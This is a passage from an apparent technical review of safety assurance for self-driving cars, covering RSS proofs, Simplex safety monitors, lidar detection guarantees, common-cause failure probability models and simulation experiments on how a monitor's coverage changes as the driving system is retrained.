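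The formula's derivation also assumes that the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind, so that the gap is smallest once both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose, in the example above, that the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the car ahead at 4. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop in a shorter distance. But the rear car would first close in by 1.9 metres while responding and then shedding its extra speed, so with a gap of one metre it would hit the car ahead. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

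### What the theorem covers

The proof uses induction to extend safety from a single moment to a journey of any length. While the gap is large enough, the car may drive freely. When the gap becomes too small, the car must respond in time and brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of the minimum gap, it can't hit the car ahead during this response. Since the response ends with the gap safe or the car stopped, the same argument applies to each later dangerous moment.

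Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. On a road with parallel lanes, the rules for responding to several nearby vehicles don't conflict, because each vehicle only limits how the car may accelerate, and the car can obey the strictest limit. They prove that **a car will never be to blame for a crash if it senses its surroundings correctly, always responds as the rules require and stays within the assumed limits on braking, acceleration and response time.** They also prove that no crashes happen if all road users follow the rules.

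The claim about blame is true almost by definition. In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it broke the rules of proper response, so one that never breaks them is never responsible. The substantive mathematical results are that a car obeying the rules will not hit a vehicle ahead that stays within its limits, and that no collisions occur if every road user obeys the rules.

A car can kill someone without being responsible under the rules. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them and is not responsible. A car passing parked vehicles may also assume that nobody hidden behind them will dash out faster than a set limit. Some crashes involving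 hidden road users can have no clear culprit under the rules. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle despite having followed every rule. The swerving driver broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. A crash rate like the one calculated earlier includes all these crashes.

Blame also depends on the model of a good driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a simulated crash with a reference driver in place of the system under test. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the paper holds the system responsible. It compares three reference drivers, including RSS, to see whether the verdict changes with the choice of driver. The main reference driver is a different model that brakes by degrees, which is closer to how humans brake than switching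 between safe and unsafe.

### A proof for the monitor as a whole

A vehicle also needs a way to enforce the RSS rule. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) proves the safety of Simplex designs that use RSS as the switching rule. The main driving system drives until the RSS condition is about to fail. A simple controller then carries out the required response, and the main system takes over again once there is enough safety margin. The proof treats the main system as a black box, so that system could be a neural network of any size. This works because, as Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, RSS reduces future safety to a condition that the car can check now.

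Eberhart and colleagues write each result in the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G

If assumption A holds throughout and P is true at the start, then the program α finishes, Q is true at the end, and the guarantee G holds throughout. The notation makes the assumptions about other drivers explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them.

In one example, a car has to cross a lane of traffic and stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. If the other vehicles keep a constant speed, it is guaranteed to reach that place without a crash. If they change speed, a second controller takes over and guarantees only that the car avoids a crash, not that it reaches the shoulder. This weaker guarantee assumes that no other vehicle hits the car from behind. Endless switching between controllers would stop the car from finishing the manoeuvre, so the researchers ruled it out by limiting the number of switches or setting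 a minimum time between them.

The design was tested in simulation with a research planner from Mazda as the main driving system. There were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place in every run in which the other vehicles didn't brake. In one run, another vehicle braked for two seconds just as the car was preparing to merge in front of a third vehicle. The car braked too, then merged behind the third vehicle instead and still reached the shoulder.

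In Eberhart and colleagues' mathematical model, a controller receives the exact position and speed of every other vehicle. Their statement that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong" is true under that assumption, but a real controller gets this information from perception software, which can be wrong.

### Perception Simplex: proving what a lidar program can detect

A following-distance rule can't help if the perception software misses the obstacle. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) set out to prove something about detection itself. Their monitor has its own detector, whereas certified control relies on the main driving system for evidence. The detector is an existing program, Depth Clustering, that finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry. It doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vans, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. The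 monitor brakes if the detector finds an obstacle that the main system has missed and that the car might hit before it could stop.

The lasers in a lidar sit one above another, so each direction gives a column of points that starts on the road nearby. The program calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next, and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two neighbouring beams hit the back of a lorry, the line between those two points is vertical, a slope of 90 degrees, while the road just before them has a slope of zero. The slope changes by 90 degrees over two steps, so at least one step changes it by 45 degrees or more, and the program always marks an obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how steeply the line rises to that point from the last point on the road.

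Nobody has a comparable argument for a large neural network that recognises objects. But this one has conditions too:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must send back a detectable signal. Fog, smoke and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam. With the lidar in a public dataset from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, that means about 18 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
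- At least one beam must reach the road in front of the obstacle.

From the angles of the beams, Bansal and colleagues work out how tall an obstacle must be for certain detection at each distance. They then turn the distance into a speed limit for the car:

maximum safe speed = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the distance within which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. Below this speed, the car always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle of the required height that the main system has missed.

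For the simulated car and an obstacle as tall as the rear of a saloon, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, about 64 km/h. This corresponds to a D of 21 metres, far less than the lidar's 100-metre range, because the beams spread out with distance and the researchers used a cautious straight-line estimate of the detectable height.

The limit depends heavily on the delay. Bansal and colleagues set the delay at 10 milliseconds, but they measured up to 48 milliseconds for the detector and the fault check together. Correcting this lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second. The delay in the brakes has a larger effect. With the braking figures from the earlier examples, a half-second delay followed by deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, the car can travel at only 14 metres per second (50 km/h) if it must stop within the same 21 metres.

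Bad weather can remove the guarantee. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would have a range of 10 metres and a speed limit of about 44 km/h. In dense fog, its range would be one metre, but its lowest beam first meets the road 3.9 metres away. No beam would return from the road in front of an obstacle, so the proof would not apply at any speed.

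In the simulation, the car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away at 5 to 40 metres per second. The researchers ran each combination of distance and speed ten times in each of three set-ups, for 2,400 runs in all. In the first, the main system drove alone. In the second, the car braked immediately, which gave the best result physically possible. In the third, the researchers deleted the stationary vehicle from the main system's list of objects and left the monitor to respond to it.

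Below 17.71 metres per second, the monitor did as well as immediate braking. Above that speed, the car crashed more often than with immediate braking, though it sometimes still stopped in time. This agrees with the theorem, but only three of the eight starting speeds were below the limit, so about 300 runs tested the guarantee, all with the same kind of obstacle. A car can still crash below the limit if it starts too close to an obstacle. At 15 metres per second and 10 metres away, for example, it can't stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

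Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on recorded data from 16 of Waymo's clear-weather scenes. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, it passed the automatic check on 7,402. They inspected the other 163 by eye, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split into pieces, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. The result is encouraging, but they judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many labels show the same object in successive frames.

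The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road. It doesn't cover the later steps that group points and filter out noise, and a fault in those steps could remove a real obstacle. It also doesn't cover cases where the main system detects an obstacle but the car still hits it. If a deer jumps into the road and the main system misses it, the monitor brakes. Once the main system detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and their monitor can't determine which is better.

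### Ruling out one kind of false intervention

A proof can also address unnecessary interventions by the monitor. In the commander/monitor design by Mehmed and colleagues, of the technology company TTTech and Mälardalen University, the monitor shares its map of free space with the main driving system, which then plans only through space that is free on both maps. They used a method called k-induction to prove that this removes false interventions caused by differences between two correctly working maps.

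Ordinary induction shows that a property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. This can fail because of a state that the program never reaches. For example, a corrupted state might satisfy the property but lead to a violation one step later. If the program can enter that state only from a violation, a program that starts correctly never reaches it, but the state still makes the induction step fail. With k-induction, the checker considers k steps in a row. For k = 2, it tests whether two successive states that satisfy the property can lead to a violation. No state that satisfies the property comes before the corrupted one, so the corrupted state no longer blocks the proof. The checker must also confirm that the property holds for the first k steps.

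Mehmed and colleagues modelled an ideal driving system that never fails and a real one whose parts can fail, and compared their outputs. Their first version relied on the strong assumption that a working monitor accepts every plan from a working main system, which they considered barely achievable when the two use different sensors and software. Sharing the free space between the two systems made this acceptance part of the design. They could then prove that if the main system works correctly, the car follows the ideal plan unless the monitor has failed.

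The model checker also produced a counterexample to the researchers' expectation that the only outcomes would be the ideal plan or no plan. In it, a faulty main system makes a different plan that is still good enough to pass. An expert built the model and proof in less than a month, and the check takes seconds on a laptop.

The proof's omissions matter more for safety. A broken monitor can still reject a good plan and trigger the backup system. The model allows only one part to fail at a time, so it excludes common-cause failures. It also doesn't cover whether the monitor approves dangerous plans. It contains no roads or vehicles, only abstract symbols for terms such as "free space" and "trajectory", and it assumes that two correct maps always leave a path in common. On a narrow street, a monitor that outlines a parked lorry half a metre too wide might leave no path at all. The car would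 stop unnecessarily, and under the model this would be a monitor failure rather than a false intervention.

### Do proofs only move the difficulty?

Critics can fairly object that a proof covers the arithmetic of braking but takes as given the harder part of driving, which is knowing what is on the road and what other people will do. Koopman and colleagues, who examined RSS in a project funded by Intel, where one co-author worked, list many ways real roads break its assumptions. Brakes can overheat or get wet. The car ahead can hit a fallen boulder and slow down faster than the assumed braking limit. One car's tyres can be on a cleared strip of road while the next car's are on ice. Sensor readings contain random errors, and several bad readings can occur in a row.

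A car that always assumed the worst braking conditions would be safe from rear-end crashes, but it would have to keep too large a gap to be useful on an ordinary motorway. For two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum gap of 40.5 metres when the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the car ahead at no more than 1 g. If the rear car may be on ice, with braking as low as 0.05 g, and the car ahead may stop instantly, the minimum gap is 727 metres.

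One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions called micro-ODDs, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers can then prove that a following gap is safe under the worst conditions each region allows. It is still hard to establish whether the car has picked the right region, but engineers can collect evidence on it. A car could occasionally brake lightly to test its grip, or switch to the icy micro-ODD before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. If a ball rolls into the street, the car could switch to a micro-ODD that allows for a child running after it.

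Software can also check a proof's assumptions while the car drives. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes ModelPlex, which generates two checks from a proof. One tests whether each command from the main system is among those that the proof allows. The other compares the car's actual movement with the mathematical model. If the two don't match, the proof no longer applies to this car on this road.

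Lin and colleagues used the check on commands to supervise a neural network that drove a simulated racing car. Small disturbances often made the car break the proved conditions, and intervening each time would have slowed it down needlessly. They therefore added a second monitor that calculates every position the car could reach in the near future. The fallback takes over only if one of those positions touches an obstacle or the edge of the track. They assumed that their model of the car was accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check on the model works.

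The reply is strongest for conditions that change slowly and that the car can measure, such as visibility or the state of its own brakes. It is weaker for grip, because the clearest sign of ice may come when the car is already braking hard. It is weakest for other people's behavior, because no sensor can measure how hard the driver ahead will brake in two seconds. A developer can still count how often drivers exceed the assumed limit and use that to estimate how often the guarantee will lapse. The resulting safety claim is a probability that depends only partly on the proof.

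### Monitors for learned planners

The main driving system is increasingly a single neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of such systems, most published work on them reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and practical vehicles will probably need a monitor to constrain the network.

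Large planning networks still can't be verified directly. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that verification tools can handle a few hundred neurons, while the planners they study often have millions. They instead verify a much smaller network that steers the robot along the planner's paths. They collect paths for which the proof succeeds and have the robot choose among these to imitate the original planner. This method made several planners safer in simulations of ground robots and quadcopters, and on a real wheeled robot. They didn't test it on a road vehicle.

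A separate monitor checks only the path the planner produces, so it avoids the problem of the planner's size. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is still used for this purpose, but it covers distances and speeds, not errors of meaning such as misunderstanding a police officer's signal. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) identifies such errors as a major obstacle. Safety rules in ordinary language are vague, and a monitor that uses a language model to interpret them could itself misread the scene.

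*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) takes a narrower approach for networks that produce a written explanation along with a path. Its monitor checks whether the two agree, for example whether a car described as giving way slows down. The check can still pass when the network has missed a cyclist, because the explanation and the path may both leave the cyclist out.

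## Probability models of a driver and its monitor failing together

When a check overlooks the same cyclist as the planner, this is an example of a common-cause failure. Engineers use probability models to estimate how often such failures happen, because proofs don't give their frequency.

Suppose the main driving system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor also misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. The general rule, with A as the main system and B as the monitor, is:

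P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The last factor is one minus the monitor's coverage. If A and B fail independently, this factor equals B's ordinary failure probability, because the pedestrians A misses are no harder for B to detect than any others. Engineers can then test the two systems separately. About 3,000 test encounters without a failure give 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Showing directly that both systems miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million encounters would take about three million encounters.

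### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their plan for testing perception on this saving. They put the risk of a fatal crash with a human driver at about one per million hours and want a self-driving car to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. Without further assumptions, testers would need more than a billion hours of recorded driving to check that rate, about what 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

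The researchers instead propose three channels, which are subsystems that each judge whether a situation is dangerous, using different technology. The car follows the majority, so a dangerous mistake requires two channels to be wrong at once. There are three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake, missing a danger and reacting to one that isn't there. If each channel makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, then:

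P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp²

Here c limits the dependence between two channels, which make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. About 10⁵ examples per channel can therefore replace 10⁹ for the whole system.

The saving disappears if c is large. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and, for any two channels, 1% of one's failures coincide with a failure of the other. Then c is 1,000 and the bound is 600 times the target. Testing the channels separately can't reveal a large c, because it doesn't show which failures coincide.

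To argue that c is small, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. They say fog affects both cameras and lidar, but expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. The argument about cameras and radar is plausible, but the one about cameras and lidar is weaker because fog and haze also shorten a lidar's range, so it can miss objects too.

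Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) applies the idea to two channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. The company was developing each channel in a separate fleet of cars and expected to need tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions. Its chief executive compared the chance of both channels failing together to the chance of an iPhone and an Android phone crashing at once. The comparison works for unrelated software bugs, but not for shared conditions such as fog, which can impair both channels at the same time.

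Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz make a similar claim for the Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule. If each of the three systems fails with probability at most ε, and they fail independently, the combined error is of order ε². The rule can go wrong in three ways:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong.
- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rejects it, but the Fallback is wrong too.

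Each case requires two failures, so the total probability is at most 3ε². In the example, each system fails once in 1,000 hours, which gives at most three combined failures per million hours. But if heavy snow disabled two of the systems once every 100,000 hours, that alone would add ten combined failures per million hours. The theorem assumes that failures are independent, so it is not evidence that such events are rare.

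### Why separately built channels fail together

Two teams can work without any contact and still produce programs that fail together, because some situations are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee put this idea into a probability model. The difficulty of a situation x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that developers might have written will fail in it. Two separately developed programs fail together in that situation with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations gives:

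P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The simple product is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning that every situation is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than the product predicts.

Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and each of two channels misses 10% of pedestrians in fog and none in clear weather. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted rate of one encounter in a million in which both miss the same pedestrian. But even if the channels fail independently within fog, both miss 1% of the pedestrians there, or one in 10,000 encounters overall, which is 100 times the predicted rate.

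Different kinds of channel can find different situations hard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for this case, from a later model by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A camera that fails only in fog and a radar that fails only beside metal bridges would fail together only beside a metal bridge in fog. If the car never encountered that combination, the two would fail together less often than independence predicts. This is the best case for using different sensors, but engineers seldom know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

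Experiments with ordinary software support the model. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately for the same task, and the programs failed together too often for their failures to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby note that combining versions could still improve reliability considerably on average, but that the experiments don't show how much a particular system gains. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise conclude that diversity can be expected to help, but that a particular system's reliability is hard to assess.

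Airbus has long used diverse software for flight control, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use it. However, in 2008 a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data caused an accident on an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. That software had no diverse backup. A car with two planners but one shared perception program would have the same weak point.

### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

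Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, tested whether neural networks fail independently. They measured dependence by the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail on the same inputs. If each network fails with a small probability p and the system fails only when both do, then:

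P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If ρ is much larger than p, the first term dominates. To reach a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁹, two independent networks each need to fail no more than once in about 32,000 examples. With a correlation of 0.01, each must fail no more than once in ten million, so redundancy reduces the test data needed by a factor of about 100 instead of about 32,000. Gottschalk and colleagues say that correlations this low are rare in nature.

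They also calculate that proving the correlation to be low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because failures of both networks together are rare. If each network fails once in 32,000 examples, testers need about 32,000 examples to find one failure of the first network, and about 32,000 such failures to find one in which the second network fails too. That is about a billion examples in all. A faster source of failures, such as a simulator, could reduce the testing time, but only if the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

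In the experiments, networks classified handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines. When two networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the structure of one network or how its initial weights were set made almost no difference.

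Five networks were each about 91% accurate on letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million, but all five were wrong on about 4% of letters.

The researchers then penalised pairs of networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from more than 91% to about 72%. To imitate different sensors, they also showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation was about 0.24, much lower than for networks shown identical images but still far too high to save much testing.

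These were small academic tasks with high error rates, and two views of a digit differ much less than a camera image and a radar signal. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't apply directly to real combinations of sensors. Camera and radar errors may well be closer to independent, but a developer who relies on independence needs evidence from those sensors on the road.

### When a better driver makes a worse pair

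In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) extend the difficulty model to a program and its checker, a pair like a main driving system and its monitor. They find that such a pair is just as hard to assess as two versions of the same program, even though its parts do different jobs and so may seem less prone to shared errors. A checker has no coverage figure of its own, because coverage depends on which errors the checked program makes. They also observe that engineers argue about duplicate programs but accept simple checkers as obviously good practice.

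In an invented example, a main driving system gets into 100 hazardous situations over some distance. Eighty are easy for the monitor, such as a stationary car in the lane, and it prevents 95% of those crashes. Twenty are hard, such as a cyclist who appears late from behind a van, and the monitor prevents only 20% of those crashes. The table compares this system with two possible improved versions that use the same monitor.

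| Main driving system | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 80% |
| Improved, with no new hazards | 10 | 20 | 0.5 + 16 = 16.5 | 45% |
| Improved, with ten new hard hazards | 10 | 30 | 0.5 + 24 = 24.5 | 39% |

In the last row, the improved system gets into 60% fewer hazardous situations than the original, yet the vehicle crashes more often. A developer who assumed coverage was still 80% would expect eight crashes, about a third of the true number. The monitor still helps, because without it there would be 40 crashes.

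In the second row, retraining has removed 70 easy hazards without adding any, so the vehicle is safer even though coverage, the share of crashes that the monitor prevents, has fallen. Popov and Strigini state that a change is sure to help only if it corrects some failures and causes none in situations that the program previously handled. Their counterexample is a bug fix that removes errors the checker used to detect but introduces others that it misses. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in many situations at once, so a developer can rarely show that the condition holds. Terrosi and colleagues later observed coverage falling in this way in a simulation.

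Testing the monitor on a standard set of hazards doesn't solve the problem. If half the test cases were easy and half hard, the measured coverage would be 57.5%. That coverage would imply 42.5 crashes for the original system, which has 20, and 17 for the last version, which has 24.5. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it can't be treated as cautious.

A similar problem arises with fault injection, in which engineers introduce errors to see whether the monitor catches them. Popov and Strigini accept this method for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, since a stronger beam of the same radiation produces the same mix of faults, only more often. They trust it much less for design errors, because the errors that engineers inject may not resemble those already in the program. For example, deleting a vehicle in the Perception Simplex simulation didn't show which objects a real perception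 network would miss.

Developers can reduce the error by measuring coverage separately for each type of hazard and recalculating the total whenever the mix changes. In the example, the 95% and 20% figures stay correct when the mix changes. In practice, late-appearing cyclists differ from one another, and a new version may meet more of the worst cases, so the coverage measured for them may no longer hold.

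### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid even if failures are not independent. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and had a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly argue that it has no design faults.

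They therefore replace the probability that the simple channel fails on a particular demand with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, the argument is:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
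2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so a failure of A on one demand doesn't make it more likely.

It follows that P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B. Hard situations no longer invalidate the product, because a perfect channel handles them all and an imperfect one is assumed to prevent no failures.

The result holds for given values of p_A and p_B, but assessors have to estimate both. If they see A fail in testing, they may suspect that its designers misunderstood the safety requirements, and that B's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such shared doubts and other common causes:

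P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, so the total, C + p_A × p_B, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Stronger evidence about the two channels might reduce the product p_A × p_B to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total just above 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Povyakalo propose another method, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

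For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby use rates:

rate of unprevented failures ≤ M + F_A × p_B

F_A is the rate at which the main system fails, and M is the rate of failures from anything it shares with the monitor, such as sensors. Applied to a car, the bound has four main conditions:

- The monitor must have a credible chance of never failing. A single failure in the final tests ends the claim.
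- The monitor's action must be enough to make the vehicle safe.
- M must include every shared cause of failure.
- The property that the monitor checks must correspond to the real danger.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows how the last condition can fail. In 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor, working as specified, treated such readings as implausible, attributed them to a failed data connection, and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

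The rate of false interventions needs its own estimate. Littlewood and Rushby calculate it from the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can cause false alarms and how often it would raise them if it did. They require much stronger evidence when a false alarm would be harmful, as it can be when a car brakes hard on a motorway.

### Can a monitor that relies on perception qualify?

A neural network that recognises pedestrians does not meet the first condition, because its developers expect it to miss some pedestrians, as SMIRK's did. For such a monitor p_B is 1, and the bound is no lower than the main system's failure rate. The monitor may still prevent many crashes, but developers have to measure its coverage.

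Littlewood and Rushby see a similar limit for any monitor that infers danger from sensor data. The inference works better in some situations than others, so assessors can estimate its reliability but can't call it perfect.

A monitor based on geometry can partly meet the first condition. The 32-line checker in certified control might be perfect at checking its certificate, and the slope test in Perception Simplex might be perfect at finding obstacles when the laser beams return as assumed. The developer can then claim a small p_B for the calculation and count in M everything the calculation doesn't cover, including fog, obstacles too thin to detect, and pedestrians who appear too close for the car to stop. Not all of these cases are shared faults in the original sense, but they would otherwise be left out of the total.

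Suppose the main system gets into a hazardous situation once every 100,000 miles, and the checker's logic has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one crash per 100 million miles. If 1% of the hazardous situations fall outside the checker's assumptions and all of them end in a crash, M is one crash per 10 million miles. M is then ten elevenths of the total, and further proof work on the checker's code could remove only the remaining eleventh.

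This method appeals to developers who often retrain the driving software, because p_B stays the same as long as the monitor and its task do. Each new version of the software requires a new estimate of F_A, but the proof about the monitor's logic remains valid. But M can change with every version. If the new software drives faster in fog, hazardous situations will fall outside the monitor's assumptions more often, even though nobody has altered the monitor.

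## Experiments in simulation and on test tracks

In a simulator, researchers can run a car through the same trip with and without its safety monitor, and let it crash. This lets them measure coverage directly, and measure it again after retraining the main driving system. Terrosi and colleagues did this to test whether coverage can fall as the driving improves, as the arithmetic of easy and hard hazards suggests.

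### One monitor and five versions of a driver

The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator with a virtual city. The main driving system was a single neural network that controlled the car directly from sensor data. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. The researchers saved it at five stages of training, labelled C1 to C5.

The monitor had no learned parts and used a lidar, a sensor the main system did not have. It found objects in the lidar data, compared two successive scans to estimate how fast they were approaching, and braked hard if the car was about to get too close to an object to stop in time.

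Each version of the driver attempted 150 routes at four traffic levels with four sets of random events, for a total of 2,400 trips. Normal traffic meant 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the city. The other three levels had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, or both. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.

The researchers recorded the driver's actions and replayed each trip exactly with the monitor switched on. The monitor could raise alarms at any time, but it could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car down, and it would never have met the hazard that it had crashed into before. If the monitor prevented the crash, the researchers counted a success and ended the trip.

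The table compares the two best drivers, C2 and C5. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.1200 | 0.1247 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.1296 | 0.1472 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.1725 | 0.2040 |
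| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.1924 | 0.2200 |

The monitor lowered the crash rate of all five drivers at every traffic level, but it reversed the ranking of C2 and C5. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The ranking also reversed at the other three traffic levels, though in normal traffic the difference was only 4%. C2 with the monitor was the safest combination at every level.

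A developer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed the same coverage for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

More training did not always reduce coverage. Between C1 and C2, the driver's own crash rate in normal traffic almost halved while coverage stayed at 76%. With the monitor, the crash rate in normal traffic fell by 45% from the first version to the last, but it was even lower in between, which a developer comparing only those two versions would have missed.

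Chance could explain part of the reversal. Each driver made 600 trips at each traffic level and could crash only once per trip, so with twice the vehicles, the monitor failed to prevent at most 240 of C5's crashes and 150 of C2's. An 18% difference between rates based on so few crashes could be due to chance. The average rate over all four traffic levels was 13% higher with C5, which is harder to attribute to chance. The drop in coverage from 75% to 60% is much too large to be due to chance.

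The table's crash rates also exclude any harm that braking on a false alarm might cause, because the experiment let the monitor brake only when a crash was imminent. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps per second, that is two to six steps per minute, though several of those steps may belong to one alarm.

The driver was also far from ready for the road. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues chose an immature driver on purpose, because a good one would have too few crashes to measure. They present the result as proof that the effect can happen, and they say that their numbers don't apply to real vehicles. Estimating how often the effect occurs would require training many drivers, but this study trained only one driver, and only once.

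### One monitor on several drivers

Two later experiments allow a rough comparison because each tested a single monitor on three different drivers. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the learned planners TCP, UniAD and VAD. Its monitor predicts where the car and everyone around it will be over the next three seconds, with a safety margin that grows over that period. If enough recent checks predict a collision, a simpler, hand-written driver takes over. This driver can steer around an obstacle as well as brake, and it hands back control after a run of clear checks.

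The researchers tested each driver in CARLA with the monitor on and off, on 220 short routes and 20 long ones, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives collisions per kilometre.

| Driver | Short routes, alone | Short routes, with monitor | Long routes, alone | Long routes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.64 | 3.01 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 11.17 | 2.33 |
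| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 16.09 | 2.59 |

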